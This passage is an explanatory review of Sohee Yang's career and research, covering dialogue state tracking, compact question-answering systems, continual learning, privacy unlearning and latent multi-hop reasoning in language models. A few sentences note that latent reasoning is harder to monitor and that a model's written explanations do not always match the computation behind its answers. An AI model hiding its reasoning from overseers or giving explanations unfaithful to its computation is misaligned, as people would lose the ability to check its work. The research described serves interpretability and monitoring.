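# Sohee Yang: career and research, from Naver and KAIST to UCL and Google DeepMind

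## Who is Sohee Yang, and where has she studied and worked?

Sohee Yang researches natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. She worked as an engineer at the South Korean internet company Naver and took a master's degree at KAIST, a South Korean research university. In March 2023 she began a doctorate at University College London (UCL), half of which she spends at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Her best-known papers test whether a language model can combine two facts it has stored without writing down the step in between.

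The standard example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, in which Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person completes it in two steps, first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling that his mother is Lula. A model may take the same two steps, or it may have picked up the answer some other way, and we can't tell which from the word "Lula" alone.

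### Some terms

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. If the model correctly completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" without consulting a document, the fact must be somewhere in the weights, even though nobody typed it in. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge.

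Alternatively, a program can search a collection such as Wikipedia, find a promising passage and take the answer from it. An editor can correct a wrong document in a minute, and a user can see which passage an answer came from. Correcting a fact stored in a model's weights, or tracing an answer back to its source, is a research problem. Yang worked on systems that look things up towards the end of her time at Naver, and on both kinds of system at KAIST. Since then she has worked mostly on knowledge stored in weights.

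Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained model by measuring, and sometimes altering, the numbers it computes between question and answer. Some of a model's reasoning can be read directly, because the model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. In latent reasoning, the steps happen inside the computation and don't appear in the text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) write in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that latent reasoning is worth studying for safety because it is less visible and therefore harder to monitor.

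A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the output as a thinking process between two special markers, followed by the response. Reasoning models often backtrack or check their own work during the thinking process.

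### Handong, Kakao and Naver

The dates below come from Yang's curriculum vitae of 24 May 2023 (Yang, 2023). She studied computer science and engineering at Handong Global University in South Korea from March 2014 to February 2018. From June 2016 she also worked in the university's deep learning laboratory under In-Jung Kim, on software to identify what a person talking to a machine wants. She would work on that problem for more than three years. From January to June 2018 she was a research intern at Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, where she worked on language understanding for a dialogue system and on a generator of synthetic data for it.

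From September 2018 to February 2021, before starting graduate school, Yang was a research engineer in the Clova AI division of Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine. Her first product, until October 2019, was AiCall, a phone agent for contact centres. She worked on its language understanding component, which takes the text produced by speech recognition and turns it into something a booking system can act on.

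She also did research on conversation while working on the product. A 2019 paper covered AQM+, a method for a program to generate questions in a dialogue about an image. In 2020 she and thirteen coauthors published ClovaCall, a corpus of Korean speech for training contact centres' speech recognition.

The third project, SOM-DST, is the closest to what a phone agent has to do. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), presented at the ACL conference in 2020, describes a method for keeping a running record of what a user wants. This record, called the dialogue state, is a table in which each row is a slot, such as the price range of a restaurant or the destination of a taxi. The team's version had 30 slots covering restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions.

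Some earlier systems filled each slot from a fixed list of values. MultiWOZ 2.1, one of the two collections of conversations the team tested on, has 4,510 candidate slot-value pairs, which would not include a restaurant that opened last week. Other systems wrote the values freely, word by word, so they could handle a new restaurant, but many of them recomputed every slot after each exchange, including slots nobody had mentioned.

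SOM-DST keeps the old table and overwrites only what has changed. At each turn a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, reads the current exchange, the one before it and the table as it stood. It then picks one of four operations for every slot:

- *carry over* keeps the old value;
- *delete* empties the slot;
- *don't care* records that the user has no preference;
- *update* calls for a new value.

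The slot goes to a second component only for an update. This component writes the new text and can copy words from the conversation or the old table.

In an invented example, a caller has asked to book a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre for four people on Friday at seven. The caller now says that the price no longer matters, that Saturday would be better, and that the time should be removed from the booking until the others have replied.

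| Restaurant slot | Before | Operation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Italian | carry over | Italian |
| Area | centre | carry over | centre |
| Number of people | 4 | carry over | 4 |
| Price range | cheap | don't care | no preference |
| Day | Friday | update | Saturday |
| Time | 19:00 | delete | (empty) |

The other 24 slots are empty and carry over unchanged. The second component writes only one word for the whole turn. Real conversations also needed little new text. On the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set, SOM-DST wrote new text for an average of 1.14 slots per turn, while an earlier system, TRADE, wrote all 30. SOM-DST took 27 milliseconds per turn, compared with 340 for TRADE.

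The usual measure of success, joint goal accuracy, is a harsh one: a turn counts as correct only if every slot in the table is right. SOM-DST reached 51.72% on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 53.01% on MultiWOZ 2.1, a version of the same conversations with corrected labels. At the time these were the best results for systems that write values freely. (A system that picked from fixed lists did slightly better on 2.1, with 53.30%.)

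The lead came mainly from two of the five domains, taxis and trains. On taxi slots, SOM-DST got 59.96% of turns right, while the two rivals with comparable figures got 33.80% and 23.05%. On restaurants it was slightly behind one of them. Taxis tend to come up at the end of complicated conversations. Of the 175 test dialogues in which the user changed domain more than once, 140 ended with a taxi. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the explicit table helped here because it preserves details from early in the conversation. This seems sensible, though they did not isolate the cause.

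Most of the remaining errors came from deciding what to change. When they gave the model the correct operations and left it only the writing, accuracy rose from 53.01% to 89.85%. When they gave it the correct text and left it to choose the operations, accuracy rose only to 56.37%. Deletion was the hardest decision. The test set has 109 deletions among some 221,000 operations, and the model scored 2.86 on them, where 100 would mean it missed none and made none wrongly, so it would most likely have left the seven o'clock in the table in the invented booking.

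In October 2019, Yang moved to Clova's optical character recognition product, which turns a picture of a document into text. Recognition produces only the words and their positions on the page. Until she left, Yang worked on the text parser, which identifies what the words stand for, such as which number on a receipt is the total and which is the price of the coffee.

### From Naver to KAIST

dblp's *Sohee Yang*, her page in a computer-science bibliography, lists a 2020 preprint on understanding documents of this kind. One of her co-authors on it was Minjoon Seo, who was a colleague at Naver before he was her adviser. The two wrote a second preprint that year, on question answering, while she was still an engineer. Yang's profile on GitHub, the code-sharing site, points to the program for a further joint paper, from 2021, and that program is in Clova's account. Their work on answering questions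 with small systems also won a first place in EfficientQA, a competition at the NeurIPS conference of 2020.

In March 2021, the month after she left Naver, Yang began a master's degree in artificial intelligence at KAIST with Seo as her adviser. She finished in February 2023. She lists her research topics for those two years as information retrieval, prompt-based learning (getting a model to do a task by wording the input well) and continual learning (adding new knowledge to a trained model over time). Her Naver projects had been about conversations and documents, but much of her KAIST work was about the knowledge stored in a language model and how to change it.

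### UCL and DeepMind

Yang began her doctorate at UCL in March 2023, with Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel as her advisers. Both had earlier been co-authors with her and Seo on the EfficientQA report, which has several dozen authors.

She divides her time equally between UCL's natural language processing group and DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023. Riedel, who also supervises her at UCL, and Elena Gribovskaya host her at the company, where she is a part-time research scientist intern. The company pays her full tuition. Yang gives the same topic for both positions, "Interpretability and Controllability of LLMs" (large language models). Controllability here means being able to deliberately change what a model knows or does. Because they share a topic and a supervisor, the two positions look much more like a single research project than a doctorate with a separate job.

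Yihong Chen had a similar arrangement, completing a UCL doctorate under the same two advisers through a programme that the university hosted jointly with Meta AI. Still, readers of Yang's papers should know that a company that builds language models pays for part of the work. Her first paper on joining facts tested models from Meta, a competitor of that company.

She worked with a fairly small group of co-authors in these years. Gribovskaya and Nora Kassner were at Google DeepMind when they wrote the two 2024 papers with her. Kassner, a research scientist who works on knowledge and reasoning in deep learning models, had previously been at Meta AI and done a doctorate at the University of Munich. She was still at Google DeepMind in September 2025.

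Mor Geva, who specialises in interpretability, and Riedel were the corresponding authors on both 2024 papers. At the time, Geva had posts at Google Research and Tel Aviv University. The university's staff page *Dr. Mor Pipek*, which uses her other surname, lists her as a senior lecturer from 2023, and she still held that post in August 2026. In *How AI language models 'think'*, an article for general readers, Geva says that one reason to look inside models is that the explanations they write do not always match the computation that produced the answer. Yang was later a visiting student at Tel Aviv University, where she did her 2025 work on reasoning models.

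Sang-Woo Lee has worked with her the longest, co-writing AQM+, SOM-DST, ClovaCall and, later, the 2025 paper. Underline's *Sang-Woo Lee*, a conference biography from his Naver years, describes him as head of the language research team at Naver AI Lab and technical leader of the Clova team that modelled language for chatbots and phone agents. He had also been an adjunct professor at KAIST since October 2021. By 2025 his papers listed him as an independent researcher.

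In November 2025, Yang still described herself on the social network Bluesky as a doctoral student and research scientist intern with a "50/50 split" between UCL and Google DeepMind. The most recent dated evidence of her position is the March 2026 version of *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which lists her at UCL. ML Anthology's *Yang, Sohee* records the paper under the ICLR 2026 conference. Six of her nine co-authors were at KAIST, and Minjoon Seo is the last author.

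## What did her work with Minjoon Seo show about how machines store and look up facts?

Yang and Seo found that a search step for looking up facts can improve accuracy as well as speed, and that a system with such a step can fit into half a gigabyte. They and their colleagues also found ways that take little computation to add new knowledge to a model's weights and to stop the model from reproducing private text. Both kinds of change can damage other things the model has learned.

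### The retriever and the reader

Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions without being given a document that contains the answer. The usual system has two parts. A retriever picks a few promising passages out of millions, and a reader extracts the answer from them.

The retriever is fast because it handles the question and the passages separately. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too. It then scores each passage by the inner product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. If the question's vector is (2, 1), a passage at (3, 0) scores 6 and a passage at (1, 2) scores 4, so the first passage ranks higher. The vectors in these experiments had 768 numbers.

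The reader takes the question and a passage as one text and can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage. It runs once for each passage, so reading 50 passages takes about five times as long as reading 10.

Yang and Seo (2020), in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, tested whether the retriever is just a substitute for the reader that uses less computing power. If it were, a system with unlimited computing power could skip the retriever and have the reader go through all of Wikipedia. They ran the test on DPR, a widely used system from Facebook researchers, and gave the reader between 1 and 2,000 passages for each of 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Accuracy peaked at 30 passages and then steadily fell.

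In theory this shouldn't happen, because a reader can learn any scoring rule that a retriever can. But DPR takes its answer only from the passage its reader ranks highest, so every extra passage is another chance for a wrong one to rank first.

Differences in training might also explain the fall. DPR's retriever was trained on more wrong passages than its reader, and on more random ones. When Yang and Seo retrained the reader with random wrong passages, the peak came even earlier, at 5. When they used 67 wrong passages per question instead of 23, still fewer than the retriever's 127, the peak moved only to 40. They conjecture that compressing everything into two vectors makes the retriever more robust in a very large search. Running the reader over all of Wikipedia would test this directly, but that was not feasible for them.

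The exact number is probably specific to this reader. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two best systems with no size limit each retrieved 100 passages per question and used a newer kind of reader that combines evidence from many passages.

### Training the retriever to imitate the reader

If each part has its own strengths, the retriever might improve by learning from the reader. Yang and Seo used knowledge distillation, in which one model trains to match the outputs of another. Both parts score the same 16 passages for a question. A formula called softmax then turns each set of scores *z* into probabilities, after dividing them by a "temperature" *T*, here 3:

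P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Training adjusts the retriever to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they agree:

D = Σ P_reader(i) × ln[P_reader(i) / P_retriever(i)]

If the reader scores three passages 6, 3 and 0, dividing by 3 gives 2, 1 and 0, which become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Without the division they would be 95%, 5% and 0.2%, and the retriever would learn little about how the second passage compares with the third. If the retriever scores the same passages 3, 6 and 0, it ranks the first two in the wrong order, and the divergence is 0.42, which training pushes towards zero.

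Yang and Seo measured the results by exact match, the share of questions where the system's answer is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. When the reader was given only one passage, exact match on Natural Questions rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. The best score at any number of passages rose only from 41.5% to 42.1%, but the improved system reached its best with 10 passages, while the original needed 50, so the practical gain was mostly speed.

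Some of the five-point gain probably came from the additional training itself. The retriever's top passage contained the answer for 54.2% of questions with distillation, and for 52.4% when training continued without it.

Yang and Seo had expected better retrieval to raise the final scores more than it did. They suggest that briefly retraining the reader to suit the new retriever may not be enough. They also lacked the computing power to try the method on Fusion-in-Decoder, the strongest system of the time, which scored 51.4%.

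### From 77.5 gigabytes to 485 megabytes

A system that looks up facts has to store the text it searches. In DPR, the text of Wikipedia and the passage vectors took up 75 of the 77.5 GB. In *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Yang and Seo (2021) cut the total to 484.69 MB, 160 times smaller. The table gives the size after each step and the exact-match scores on the development set of the EfficientQA contest and the test set of Natural Questions.

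| Step | Size | EfficientQA development | Natural Questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPR | 77.5 GB | 36.78% | 41.52% |
| Filter the passages | 7.0 GB | 34.06% | 36.51% |
| Shorten the vectors | 3.9 GB | 32.67% | 35.73% |
| Use a smaller network | 2.9 GB | 32.61% | 31.66% |
| Encode questions and passages with one network | 2.8 GB | 32.78% | 31.99% |
| Use the same network for reading | 2.7 GB | 31.67% | 30.72% |
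| Fine-tune it further | 2.7 GB | 34.44% | 32.63% |
| Compress everything | 485 MB | 34.33% | 32.60% |

The first step saved the most. A classifier scored all 21 million passages by how likely they were to help answer a question, and Yang and Seo kept the 1.2 million that scored highest. They then used only 128 numbers per vector and replaced BERT with MobileBERT, a network about a quarter of the size.

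DPR has three separate networks, for questions, for passages and for reading. Yang and Seo merged the first two by adding a signal that marks the input as a question or a passage. They then distilled a full-sized reader into the merged network, while continuing to train it on retrieval so that it could still find passages. Accuracy dropped, but further training that alternated between retrieval and reading raised it above its earlier level.

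The last step was mostly engineering. They stored each number in the vectors in one byte instead of four, halved the precision of the weights, compressed the files and moved to a lighter software package. Together, these changes lowered accuracy on the EfficientQA questions by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Overall, accuracy fell by 2.45 points on the EfficientQA development set, about 4 on its test set and 8.92 on the Natural Questions test set. The EfficientQA development figure probably understates the loss, because Yang and Seo trained the passage filter on passages that a retriever had found for known questions, including the ones in that set. In the separate Natural Questions experiment, the filter's training data covered the development questions but not the test questions, and filtering lowered accuracy by 3.06 points on the development set and 5.01 on the test set.

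Even so, the small system did far better than a model of the same size that relied on its weights alone. It scored 32% on the EfficientQA test set, while a version of Google's T5 language model packaged in 487 MB scored 18%. A T5 system more than ten times larger scored 28%. At this size, and with the models of 2020, using some of the space to store text worked better than using it all for weights.

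### The EfficientQA contest

The contest drew 39 submissions from 18 teams. One of its four tracks was for the most accurate system under 500 MiB, counting code, text and weights. The Naver system came second in that track's automatic scoring, with 32.06%. A team from UCL and Facebook came first with 33.44%, a lead of about 25 questions out of 1,800. That team included Riedel and Stenetorp, who later advised Yang.

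The other team's system stored passages, but the UCL and Facebook system stored 2.3 million machine-generated questions with their answers. It found the stored question most similar to the user's and returned its answer.

Human raters reversed the order. Min and colleagues had three people judge each answer and counted it as definitely correct if at least two said so. By that measure, Naver scored 42.23% and the UCL and Facebook team scored 39.40%. Naver's lead was larger on questions that none of the raters found ambiguous, where it scored 49.71% against 42.06%.

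Exact-match scoring was too strict for all the systems, since it marks "about 930 BCE" wrong if the reference answer is "around 930 BCE". The Naver system's score rose the most when people judged the answers, and the organisers used the human scores as their primary measure.

### Teaching a model new facts

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) measured what happens to a model's stored facts when it trains on recent news. Yang was the third author and Seo the last. The team wanted the model to learn that Cristiano Ronaldo had moved from Juventus to Manchester United without losing the fact that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu.

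They started with a T5 model whose training text ended in 2019 and 2020, and trained it further on about 222,000 recent news articles. The share of sentences about unchanging facts that it completed correctly fell from 24.17% to 12.89%, while its score on facts that had changed rose from 1.62% to 10.17%. The team divided the points lost on unchanging facts by the points gained on changed and new ones. The ratio was 1.08, so the model lost slightly more than it gained.

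The best method kept the original weights fixed and trained a small additional network beside them. The score on unchanging facts fell only to 20.29%, the score on changed facts rose to 12.66%, and the ratio was 0.28. But the model grows with every update.

Repetition made the forgetting worse. The model scored 12.89% on unchanging facts after four passes over all the articles, but only 9.68% after eight passes over about a twentieth of them, even though the second run had a tenth as many training steps. Yang also co-wrote *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), which found a similar effect in a model's original training. Each time a fact appeared, the model gave it a higher probability, but that probability fell as training moved on to other text, and it fell faster when the training data contained duplicates.

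A fixed set of news articles soon goes out of date as a source of new facts. In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a test that anyone can renew each month from Wikipedia. Yang was the fourth author. The team compared each month's English Wikipedia with the previous month's and kept only the new or altered text, which came to about 350 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 4.6 billion. They trained the language model GPT-2 Large on either the whole encyclopedia or the changes, and tested it on facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database.

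Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a model gives the correct text a low probability, so lower is better. These are the results after the third of four monthly updates, the one where plain training on the changes forgot the most:

| Method | Hours per update | Perplexity, unchanged facts | Perplexity, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole encyclopedia | about 24 | 337 | 383 |
| Changes only | about 2.5 | 465 | 368 |
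| Changes only, in added layers | about 2 | 325 | 333 |

The method in the last row froze the original weights and trained only some added layers. Averaged over both kinds of fact, it did better in all four months than training on the whole encyclopedia, and it took a twelfth of the time. But the test items were just names and relations strung together, which made perplexity high for every method. A lower perplexity doesn't mean the model could answer a question about the fact.

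The idea has held up on a much larger scale, with a smaller saving. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, extended the Wikipedia test from four months to a decade and trained models on 114 successive collections of web pages, from 2013 to 2024. Their best recipe mixed equal amounts of new and old text and gradually reduced the size of the training steps. It nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, for 2.6 times less computing. (The twelvefold saving was for a single Wikipedia update, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

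The old text mattered a great deal for general web pages, which the models forgot without it, but much less for Wikipedia facts, even those that had not changed. No method beat retraining on every test.

### Making a model forget

*TemporalWiki* did not cover deleting information from a model, which is sometimes the goal. In 2021, a South Korean chatbot called Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Removing such text from the training data and retraining the model from scratch is extremely expensive.

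Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried running training backwards on the text to be forgotten. Yang was again the third author. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a text x(1), …, x(n) is

L = −Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

The loss is small when the model gives each next token a high probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which raises the loss and makes the text less probable.

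They counted a text as forgotten once the model did no better on it than on text it had never seen, using two measures. The first was how often the model guessed the next token correctly. For the second, they gave the model openings of various lengths and checked how many ten-token runs in its continuation also appeared in the actual continuation.

In the main experiment, models of three sizes had to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each. The largest, with 2.7 billion weights, reproduced 70.4% of the ten-token runs before forgetting and 1.6% afterwards. Its average on nine general tests fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 51.9%. But the smallest model, with 125 million weights, dropped from 9.4 to 2.6 on dialogue tasks.

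Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size. When the team split the same passages into four groups and removed them one group at a time, general performance barely dropped. They concluded that developers could keep applying the method as removal requests came in.

Later papers disagree about how much damage unlearning does. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods do significant damage when applied repeatedly, and proposes a replacement. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), a survey, still describes the damage from gradient ascent as minimal or negligible, but cites a warning that unlearning one person's data can weaken other people's privacy.

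Both measures check only whether the model can reproduce the exact text. A model that no longer recites someone's address word for word might still give it in reply to a differently worded question.

### Choosing a prompt, and searching in several steps

Yang was first author of *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023), which compared methods for choosing among different wordings of a request, or prompt. These methods use only the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, so they don't need the correct answers. Yang and her colleagues showed that the existing methods were variants of one idea, which is to prefer a prompt that leads to confident answers on each input but different answers across inputs. By combining parts of these methods, they raised the chosen prompt's performance from 87.79% to 94.98% of the best available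 prompt's.

Some questions need more than one document to answer. To find out where the kind of music played by the band Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt originated, a system first has to find out what kind of music it is. *Generative Multi-hop Retrieval* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2022), on which Yang was second author, deals with finding the documents for such questions. Her later doctoral work was on joining such facts using only the information stored in a model's weights.

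The usual retriever adds the first document to the question, turns the longer text into a new vector and searches again. With each step, a vector of the same size has to represent more text. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model to retrieve a passage by writing it out word by word. At each word, an index ruled out any continuation that did not match a passage in the collection.

This model outperformed a standard retriever of the same size on all four datasets where the team compared them. On one, where the task is to find the evidence behind a science answer, it found 53.6% of the needed sentences in five attempts, compared with 31.5% for the standard retriever. It also recovered better from mistakes. When the team replaced the previous document with a random one, the standard retriever's success rate at the next step fell by an average of 72.5%, and the new model's by 45%.

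In 2020, Yang and Seo had guessed that compressing text into a single vector helps in a very large search. Here it seemed to hurt, at least once the question had grown long. Both could be true, since the earlier experiments used only short questions and a single search.

On HotpotQA, where every question needs exactly two documents, a specialised conventional retriever still scored higher than Lee and colleagues' model, 65.9% to 57.7%, when each returned its top two results. The model was also 24.6 times slower than the standard retriever when it wrote out whole passages. Lee and colleagues made it faster than the standard retriever by having it stop as soon as its output so far matched only one passage, but this reduced its accuracy somewhat.

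## Do language models connect facts without writing out the steps?

They do, but how often depends heavily on the facts and the model. In Yang's 2024 tests, when the best models knew two facts, they could combine them more than 80% of the time if the unstated link between them was a country, but only about 6% of the time if it was a year. Newer models do much better, and a 2026 test suggests one of them can manage four or five steps.

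Yang and colleagues gave two main reasons for asking the question. One is that a model that connects facts can store fewer of them. If it can go from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder, and from Stevie Wonder to his mother, it needs to store only those two facts. Otherwise it has to memorise the mother of the singer of "Superstition" separately, and do the same for each of his other songs.

The other reason is editing. Suppose a country elects a new president and an engineer updates that fact in the model's weights. If the model combines single facts, it will also give the new name when someone asks for the president of the country with a particular national anthem, but if it memorised the answer to that longer question, it will keep giving the old name.

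### Looking for Stevie Wonder inside the model

The team tested LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta. Like most large language models, these are transformers, with a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

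To test the first step, or hop, Yang and her colleagues applied this conversion early. They took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", partway up the stack, and calculated a score for "Stevie":

Recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W), read at the entry for "Stevie"

Here x is the hidden state, LayerNorm rescales it, and W turns it into a score for each token. The team then changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder, either by swapping in a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", or by changing the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted the first hop as a success if "Stevie" scored higher with the original wording, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

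For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder moves the answer in the right direction. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", called p, with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", called q:

Consistency = ½ Σ q(i) log p(i) + ½ Σ p(i) log q(i)

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the short prompt gives "Lula" 80%. The consistency is −0.80 if the long prompt gives "Lula" 50%, and rises to −0.68 if it gives 60%.

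The team nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises recall fastest, replacing x with x + α∇Recall(x), and calculated whether consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. If it did, they counted the second hop as successful. Chance would again give 50%. The test does not require the correct answer, so a model with the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother can pass if the nudge moves it towards the same wrong name.

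They ran both tests on TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts of 52 types that they built from Wikidata. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the layer where it did best.

| LLaMA-2 size | First hop, different song or other item | First hop, different relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

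The first hop succeeded in about 70% of cases, the second in about 60%, and both together in about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. Only the first hop clearly improved with model size. Yang and her colleagues suggested that this might point to a fundamental limitation in how developers designed or trained the models of the time.

The 25% baseline assumes that each hop succeeds half the time, independently of the other. A stricter baseline also assumes independence but uses the observed success rate for each hop. Multiplying the rounded averages gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, about the joint rate the team observed. For the smallest model, with the song or other item changed, the more exact figures give 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45, and the observed rate was 0.46. These are only averages, so the two hops could still be linked for particular types of prompt. But the 40% figure alone is not evidence that a successful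 first hop makes a successful second hop more likely.

The 60% for the second hop is also weaker evidence than it seems. If prompts with no real effect pass half the time, a real effect in a fifth of the prompts would produce that figure.

Some types of prompt gave much stronger evidence. According to the paper's summary, up to 23% of types show latent reasoning in more than 80% of cases. However, that count used a cut-off of 80% for each hop, or 64% for both together (0.8 × 0.8). In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed. Prompts such as "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named" passed at every model size, with joint rates between 66% and 82%.

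Yang and her colleagues think their figures might be a lower bound. They tracked only one route through the model, one layer at a time, and the model could retrieve the same information in other ways.

### Arriving too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that a language model sometimes fails to combine two facts it has learned because it identifies the bridge entity, the unnamed item that links them, in too late a layer. Yang was the third author.

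Yang and her colleagues built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the answer is Yoko Ono and the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts, is John Lennon. For each of six models, they dropped any prompt that the model could still answer with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

To find out what a hidden state contained, they copied it into another prompt that listed names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the hidden state encoded him. This method can detect a name in early layers, where converting the state directly into tokens often misses it.

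When the 32-layer version of LLaMA 3 answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 9 on average, at the end of the song's title. The answer appeared at around layer 13 or 14, at the end of the prompt. When the model answered wrongly, the bridge entity appeared at around layer 12. In three of the other five models, the bridge entity also appeared later for wrong answers than for correct ones.

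A hidden state moves only upwards through the layers. If the representation of John Lennon forms above the layers that store who his wife is, the model can't go back to retrieve that fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one and rerunning the rest of the computation, a method they called back-patching.

They tried back-patching on prompts where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them. At least one back-patch produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of these prompts, depending on the model and the position patched. The 66% came from Pythia 6.9B, and the highest figure for a Meta model was 58%.

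These figures show how many failures could be repaired if someone already knew which layers to use. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and a prompt counted as repaired if any pair worked. With that many attempts, some successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

The order of the two hops is also in dispute. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in a substantial share of queries to Llama 3, the final answer is readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, and that this becomes more common as the number of hops grows. A name may be present before a particular method can read it, so names may become readable in a different order from the one in which the model found them. But an early answer could also mean that the model never used the bridge entity.

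### Ruling out shortcuts

When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a language model could correctly answer "the United States" without working out that the year was 1984. Many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, and the United States is also a good guess for a question about a host country.

In their other 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts. They built a test called SOCRATES that leaves out queries whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as queries whose answers a model might guess.

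They then measured latent composability, which is the share of multi-hop queries a model answers correctly without a chain of thought. The measure includes only queries whose single facts the model knows, so facts it never learned don't lower its score.

Across 41 models, accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models scored above 80% when it was a country and about 6% when it was a year. The overall score was roughly 8%, close to the score for years, so year questions probably made up most of the test. Models did far better when they could write out the steps, so they could use the facts but often failed to combine them without doing so.

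Nobody can search all the text a commercial model was trained on, so some shortcuts may remain. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training also included the combined question and its answer for 450 such pairs. On the other pairs, the models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance on the combined question unless they wrote out the steps.

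Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because the facts were stored in the wrong layers. They trained the lower layers of a LLaMA 3 model on the facts needed first and higher layers on the facts needed second. Accuracy without written steps did not improve, so retrieving the first fact too late can't be the whole explanation, at least for invented facts. They speculate that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the starting point of another.

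Models did much better when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the team taught LLaMA 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out steps. It could recall the real-world fact in about 65% of cases, so it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have. A shortcut can't explain this, because no text links the fictional person to the creator of Scala.

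Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to Yang's question about editing. The model sometimes used a newly taught fact to answer questions that depended on it, but usually did not. It combined two newly taught facts only if it had seen them together, in the same training document or in the prompt.

### How much data it takes to learn two steps

Chang and colleagues, who first posted their paper as *The Coverage Principle*, studied how models learn to combine steps in the first place. They trained small models from scratch on random tables, so that no real-world knowledge could help. Each input had three symbols, and the answer was

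t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The model saw only the inputs and final answers. The output of f₁ plays the part of the bridge entity.

The paper defines pattern matching as swapping fragments that have behaved identically. Suppose the training data contain these three examples:

- A B E gives 7
- C D E gives 7
- A B G gives 2

A B and C D gave the same result when followed by E, so a model can treat them as interchangeable and infer that C D G gives 2 because A B G does. The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a model can reach through such swaps. The models did no better than chance on inputs outside it.

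One shared context was rarely enough in practice. If a model needs k of them before it treats two fragments as equivalent, Chang and colleagues proved that the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^c, where n is the number of different symbols and

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

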